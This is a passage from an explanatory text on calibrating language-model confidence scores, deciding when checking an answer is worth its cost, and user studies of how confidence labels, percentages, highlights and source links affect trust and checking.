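4. Repeat until no large gap remains.

Each correction reduces the Brier score on the labelled data by the share of answers affected times the square of the gap between stated confidence and accuracy. For example, correcting a 20-point gap in 5% of the answers reduces the score by 0.05 × 0.2² = 0.002.

Unlike isotonic regression on a single score, this procedure can improve the ranking. If citations scored at 80% are right 55% of the time and capitals scored at 75% are right 90% of the time, the capitals move above the citations. The ranking improves because the procedure uses the subject of the question, which the original score did not fully reflect.

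Fedorova, Morosini and Podimata (2026), in *Reasoning-Aware Multicalibrated Reliability Predictors for Language Models*, found that the text a model writes while reasoning contains further information about how reliable its answers are. They began with a confidence score for Qwen3-8B's answers that they had already multicalibrated by topic. For computer security questions scored between 70 and 80%, the score looked almost perfectly calibrated, with an average confidence of 76.1% and an accuracy of 74.7%. But accuracy was only 50.0% when the written reasoning had considered several plausible answers and 90.6% when it had not, so overconfidence in the first group and underconfidence in the second had cancelled out in the average.

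This example covers fewer than 100 answers, but the pattern held across four question sets. Grouping answers by topic and by features of their reasoning, such as whether it expressed doubt or revised an earlier claim, reduced the Brier score by 4.5 to 15.0% compared with grouping by topic alone. The method needs only a stable statistical link between features of the text and errors, so it can work even if the written reasoning is not a faithful account of how the model reached its answer.

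In Liu and Wu's biographies, adding the 77 groups to Platt scaling cut the typical gap in the worst group from 24 points to about 8 and lowered the overall Brier score from 0.152 to 0.143. A similar change to claim deletion made coverage more even across groups, though the improvement was smaller.

Every group on the list needs enough labelled examples that resemble the cases in use. Fedorova and colleagues warn that a score fitted on trivia may do badly on politics. Cherian and colleagues add that a longer list of groups can reduce the number of claims the filter keeps. A case that falls into none of the listed groups still has only the average guarantee.

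## Acting on a confidence score

Someone who gets an answer with a confidence score can accept the answer or check it first. Checking takes time or money, but accepting a wrong answer may be far worse.

### When a check is worth its cost

Suppose a check costs c and an uncaught error costs L. If an answer's chance of being wrong is e, accepting it unchecked costs e × L on average. Checking it costs c, assuming that a check catches and fixes every error. Accepting without a check is therefore cheaper only when

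e × L < c, or e < c/L

If a check costs $10 and an uncaught error costs $100, the user should accept an answer without checking it only when its chance of error is below 10%, that is, when the model's confidence is above 90%.

Forecasters A, B and C scored the same 1,000 answers, 300 of which were wrong. A user who followed their scores at these costs would pay very different totals:

- **A** says 70% every time, so the user checks everything and pays 1,000 × 10 = 10,000.
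- **B** says 95% for 600 answers, 30 of them wrong, and 32.5% for the rest. The user accepts the 600 and checks the other 400, which costs 30 × 100 + 400 × 10 = 7,000.
- **C** says 95% every time, so the user checks nothing and pays for all 300 errors, or 30,000.

C's poor calibration accounts for 20,000 of that bill. A user who knew that C's answers scored at 95% were right only 70% of the time would check everything and pay 10,000. B is no better calibrated than A, so the 3,000 B saves over A comes from better discrimination. Scores that identified exactly the 300 wrong answers would reduce the total to 3,000.

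Overconfidence costs more than underconfidence in this example. A forecaster who said 50% every time would be badly underconfident, but the user would only have to check everything, at a total cost of 10,000.

How useful a score is also depends on who uses it. In the table, an error always costs 100, while the cost of a check varies.

| Cost of a check | Accept if the chance of error is below | Total with A | Total with B | Total with C |
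|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 10 | 10% | 10,000 | 7,000 | 30,000 |
| 50 | 50% | 30,000 | 23,000 | 30,000 |
| 80 | 80% | 30,000 | 30,000 | 30,000 |

B's scores save money only when c/L is between 5% and 67.5%, the error rates of B's two groups. Below that range the user should check everything, and above it the user should check nothing.

A developer who flags every answer below 90% confidence has in effect set c/L at 10% for all users. Fixed bands of pLDDT, AlphaFold's per-residue confidence score, raise the same problem. Terwilliger and colleagues found errors over 2 Å in 10% of residues scoring above 90 and in 22% of those scoring between 80 and 90. At those rates, a biologist who can tolerate a 15% risk of such an error should rely only on the top band, while one who can tolerate 25% can use both.

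The rule also covers protective action. If a grower can spend 500 to save a crop worth 5,000 from frost, it makes sense to do so whenever the chance of frost is above 10%. For a neighbour whose crop is worth 1,000, the threshold is 50%. If 15 of 50 ensemble members predict frost, putting the chance at 30%, the first grower should act and the second should not. If both followed a forecast of only "frost" or "no frost", one of them would make the wrong choice.

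The harm from an error can also differ between claims in the same answer. A drug dose with a 10% chance of being wrong may need checking sooner than the year of the drug's discovery, even if the year has a 40% chance of being wrong. A reader with limited time should start with the claims where e × L is largest relative to the time needed to check them, and these may not be the claims with the lowest confidence.

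### Error rate and the share of answers accepted

Raising the cut-off for accepting answers usually lowers the error rate, but it also discards right answers, as deleting claims does. With B's scores, a user can accept all the answers with a 30% error rate, or accept only the top 60% with a 5% error rate and lose 130 right answers. A gives every answer the same score, so a cut-off can only accept all of them or none.

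*Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (2026) argues that the tradeoff between removing errors and keeping right answers is the main reason confidence scores have not solved the problem of false statements. In its example, cutting a model's error rate from 25% to 5% requires discarding more than half of its right answers. It also reports that published AUROCs for realistic factual questions mostly fall between 0.70 and 0.85.

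A simple calculation shows how much depends on the AUROC, assuming that the scores of right answers and wrong answers each follow a bell curve of the same width.

| AUROC | Right answers lost in cutting the error rate from 25% to 5% |
|---|---|
| 0.70 | 96% |
| 0.80 | 67% |
| 0.85 | 46% |
| 0.90 | 27% |
| 0.95 | 11% |

At the bottom of the typical range, the model would have to discard nearly everything. Some scientific scores do much better. For example, ipTM has an AUROC of about 0.93 for antibody complexes.

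These losses apply to a system that withholds its low-scoring answers. If the system instead shows those answers with their scores, users can check them and keep the correct ones. How well this works depends on how people respond to the scores.

### Showing nothing

A developer may reasonably show no score if the available ones are unreliable, but people don't treat an unmarked answer as uncertain. In an experiment in *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024), participants could rely on an AI assistant's answer or look it up themselves. They relied on plain answers such as "The answer is (A)" nearly 90% of the time, about as often as on answers that expressed strong certainty.

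In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) measured the gap between a model's confidence and its readers' impressions. Participants read a model's answer with its usual explanation, then estimated the chance that the answer was right. They never saw the model's confidence, which the researchers calculated from its token probabilities. The table compares how well the model's confidence and the participants' estimates separated right answers from wrong ones.

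| Model and type of question | AUROC, model's confidence | AUROC, readers' estimates |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, multiple choice | 0.75 | 0.59 |
| PaLM 2, multiple choice | 0.75 | 0.60 |
| GPT-4o, short trivia answers | 0.78 | 0.59 |

The readers did only slightly better than chance. They were also much less well calibrated than the models, and they greatly overestimated the models' accuracy on the multiple-choice questions. The size of that overestimate depends partly on the questions. The researchers deliberately included many that the models were unsure about, so GPT-3.5 and PaLM 2 got only 55% and 50% right.

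A second experiment varied the length of the explanations. GPT-3.5's long explanations had a median of 115 words, and its short ones had a median of 34. The briefest replies gave only the answer and a phrase such as "I am sure". People were more confident in answers with longer explanations, but the extra text didn't help them spot errors. Their average AUROC was 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 with the briefest replies. So a chatbot can make people more confident just by writing more, even if it shows no confidence score.

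### Words

The second experiment also varied how sure the model sounded. Some explanations began with "I am not sure", some with "I am somewhat sure" and some with "I am sure", regardless of the model's real confidence. Readers' confidence rose clearly with each step from "not sure" to "sure".

Steyvers and colleagues then estimated what would happen if a model's wording matched its confidence. They kept only the responses where the two agreed, such as "I am not sure" attached to an answer with low token probability. Readers of these responses were better calibrated and better at telling right answers from wrong ones than readers of the usual explanations. This result is a simulation, because no participant used a model whose wording consistently matched its confidence.

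In the multiple-choice experiments, participants also answered each question themselves. Matching the wording to the model's confidence helped them judge the model better but did not make their own answers more accurate. Most of them knew too little about the subjects to improve on the model. When they rejected its answer, they were right 33% of the time, while the model was right on 39% of those questions. A warning that the model is unsure is much more useful to someone who can look up the answer.

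People can quickly learn what a system's consistent wording means. In an interactive test with calibrated wording, *Relying on the Unreliable* found that participants initially relied on 94% of the confident answers and 7% of the hesitant ones. After about 20 rounds, the figures were 99% and about 1%. But a period of miscalibrated wording still harmed people's decisions after several rounds of calibrated answers.

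Confidence expressed in words is hard to combine with the checking rule. "I am somewhat sure" could mean a 10% chance of error or a 40% chance, so someone whose threshold is 20% cannot tell whether to check.

### Numbers and labels

People can use a calibrated percentage directly in the checking rule, but only if they know what it is a percentage of. In *When Should I Trust This?*, Warren, Eser and colleagues (2026) found that many do not. They interviewed eight regular chatbot users, aged 16 to 29, and showed them designs that included "85%" and "30%" confidence.

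Some interviewees took the confidence score as the chance that the answer was right. Others read it as the share of the answer that was accurate, or the share that came from the cited source. One assumed that high confidence meant the chatbot had already verified the answer, so they didn't need to check it. Several switched between meanings during the interview. Someone who reads 85% as "already verified" will check less than someone who takes it to mean that about one answer in seven is wrong.

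Warren and colleagues also surveyed 1,000 American adults who used AI at least monthly. Of these, 79% said it was important to know when a chatbot was not confident about health advice, compared with 59% for everyday information. Yet asking a chatbot for a confidence rating was one of the least common ways they checked an answer. They more often searched online or reviewed the chatbot's sources.

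In the main experiment, 5,151 people each looked at one screenshot of a chatbot answering a question about plant care, physics or the dose of a blood pressure drug. The answer was wrong in half the versions. One wrong answer was to water a snake plant every day, and another was a starting dose of 500 mg instead of 100 mg. The screenshot had either no indicator or one of five kinds: a high or low confidence label, the same label in a more prominent bubble, a percentage, a set of source icons, or source icons with a sentence expressing high or low confidence.

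The indicators changed first impressions only slightly. On a scale from 1 to 5, people rated the accuracy of answers marked as high confidence at 3.77 and low confidence at 3.62. The difference between right and wrong answers was almost exactly the same, with right answers rated 3.77 and wrong ones 3.62. A misleading indicator could therefore cancel out most of the difference people noticed on their own between right and wrong answers.

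The form of the indicator mattered even less. Most interviewees preferred percentages to labels, but in the experiment percentages produced the lowest initial trust. People were more sceptical of the medical answers whichever indicator they saw.

Participants then learned whether the answer was right and rated the chatbot again. Trust no longer differed between the kinds of indicator, but participants now trusted the chatbot far more when its answer was right than when it was wrong. This is expected, because people learn nothing more about an answer from a confidence score once they know whether the answer is right. The result doesn't show that indicators are useless beforehand, when people have to decide whether to check. The small size of the earlier effects is stronger evidence against indicators, but participants saw only a single screenshot, with nothing to decide and no chance to learn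 how reliable the indicator was.

High-confidence errors damaged trust the most. Warren and colleagues conclude that developers may do better to err on the side of low confidence. The costs of forecaster C support this conclusion, at least when an uncaught error costs much more than a check.

Source labels produced about as much initial trust as confidence labels, but trust in sources can be misplaced. *Human Trust in AI Search* (Li and Aral, 2025) reports an experiment in which 4,927 Americans rated AI-generated search results on topics such as inflation and vaccines. Reference links increased people's trust in the results and their willingness to share them, and invalid or invented links did so as much as valid ones.

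### Highlights

In principle, colouring the doubtful parts of an answer shows people where to check. The best evidence that this helps comes from *Comparing Traditional and LLM-based Search for Consumer Choice* (2023), in which participants used an AI search tool to compare cars. On one task, the tool gave a large SUV a very small cargo space because it reported the figure with the seats up instead of down. Highlighting the doubtful figure more than doubled the share of people who made the right decision. On routine tasks, where the tool was mostly reliable, accuracy was high with or without highlights.

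That highlight fell on the one number that mattered. *Generation Probabilities Are Not Enough* (Vasconcelos, Bansal and colleagues, 2023) tested what happens when highlights fall elsewhere. In the study, 30 programmers corrected faulty code written by an AI system. Each did one task without highlights, one with the lowest-probability tokens highlighted, and one with highlights on the tokens that other programmers had most often changed.

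| | No highlights | Low token probability | Likely to need editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average time (limit of 10 minutes) | 9.3 min | 9.6 min | 8.6 min |
| Share of tests the code passed | 38% | 30% | 50% |
| Share of highlighted tokens changed | – | 26% | 65% |

Highlighting low-probability tokens gave no benefit. These highlights often marked correct code, such as a new variable name, where the model could have chosen many equally good words. Programmers were significantly faster with highlights on likely edits than with highlights on low-probability tokens, but the improvement over no highlights was less certain, and the differences in tests passed could be due to chance. The likely edits came from programmers who had already corrected the same code, so the results show what a very good score might achieve. A developer would have to predict the edits for code that nobody has corrected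 yet.

Highlights can also make people more cautious about everything. In *To Rely or Not to Rely?* (Bo, Wan and Anderson, 2024), 400 people answered logic questions from the US law school admission test and estimated the number of beans in a jar. They first answered alone, then saw advice from GPT-4o and could change their answer. Half the advice on the logic questions was right.

The researchers measured whether people relied on the advice appropriately by dividing the rate at which they followed good advice by the rate at which they followed bad advice. Suppose people follow 80% of the good advice and 40% of the bad, so the ratio is 2. If highlights reduce these figures to 60% and 30%, people follow less bad advice, but the ratio is still 2 because they are no better at telling good advice from bad.

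Highlighting low-probability words had a similar effect in the experiment. On the logic questions, it helped people resist bad advice but also seemed to make them follow good advice less often, and it didn't significantly improve the ratio. A reminder to verify the answer did improve it, though only on the logic questions. The reminder was the same for every answer, so it couldn't have shown people which advice was wrong, but it may have made them read more carefully. Bo and colleagues warn that its effect could fade as people get used to it.

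Highlights may even discourage people from investigating. In Li and Aral's experiment, orange highlights for low confidence lowered trust, even when shown with green ones for high confidence. People who saw the highlights also clicked on fewer links and spent less time on the results, so lower trust alone is poor evidence that a display has made people more careful.

### How finely to divide the score

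Showing confidence in more detail does not necessarily make people check more. In *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026) gave 192 people eight difficult medical questions with answers written by a language model, half of which were wrong. One group saw no confidence information. The other groups saw either a single score for the whole answer, a score for each argument for or against it, or a colour for each word. Everyone could open links or search the web before deciding whether to accept each answer.

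| Display | Agreed with the answer | Clicked a link | Final accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| No score | 67% | 56% | 66% |
| Score for each argument | 67% | 32% | 65% |
| Colour for each word | 73% | No significant change | 65% |
| Score for the whole answer | 66% | No significant change | 62% |

Word colours increased agreement with the model, with no clear sign that the increase was limited to right answers. Scores for each argument made people less likely to click a link or search the web. Villavicencio and colleagues suggest that these participants judged reliability from the display itself. This would be a sensible way to save time if the scores were accurate, but language models are often overconfident. None of the displays significantly changed how often people reached the right answer.

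The experiment doesn't isolate the effect of detail, because the displays also differed in other ways. The word colours came from token probabilities, while the other scores came from confidence ratings the model generated as text. The scores for arguments also came with a diagram of the case for and against the answer, which may have been persuasive whatever the scores were.

People may still like detailed displays. *Facilitating Human-LLM Collaboration through Factuality Scores and Source Attributions* (2024) found that users preferred a design that colour-coded every phrase by how factual it was. Those who had rated an error-filled answer as accurate lowered their trust after seeing the scores. But the researchers wrote the answer and set the scores by hand, so the scores were more reliable than a real system's would be.

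Highlights can mark support instead of doubt. In *HoT*, Nguyen, Bolton and colleagues (2025) had models highlight the facts in a question and the parts of the answer that relied on them. The highlights helped people confirm right answers faster and more accurately, but tended to convince them that wrong answers were right.

### Making checks work better

The checking rule assumes that a check catches every error and never rejects a right answer. But even without confidence scores, and with a search engine beside the answer, Villavicencio and colleagues' participants accepted about half of the wrong answers and rejected about 18% of the right ones.

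Suppose a check catches half the errors but turns 18% of right answers into wrong ones. Checking then pays only if

0.5 × e × L − 0.18 × (1 − e) × L > c

If a check counts as a loss of 10 and an error as a loss of 100, checking is worthwhile only when the chance of error exceeds about 41%, instead of the 10% that would apply if checks were always right. Even if checks took no effort, they would do more harm than good whenever the chance of error was below about 26%. These figures are a rough guide, because the questions were unusually hard and participants did not look up every answer. But they show why a well-calibrated score may not improve decisions if people have no reliable way to check.

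Making the score part of a checking tool can help. Mei, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *U-Lens*, first watched 12 people read long AI-written texts and mark anything doubtful. The readers marked single words, whole passages and apparent conflicts between sentences. One asked how something observed in 1054 could have been first detected in 1968. Separate confidence scores for the two dates would not have shown the conflict.

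The U-Lens tool groups doubtful material into a list to inspect, with the most important items first. It explains why each item is doubtful and suggests what to do about it. In a test with 18 people who had limited time to check an answer, U-Lens made checking more efficient than ordinary confidence markings did. It also helped people direct their effort better and made the workload feel lighter.
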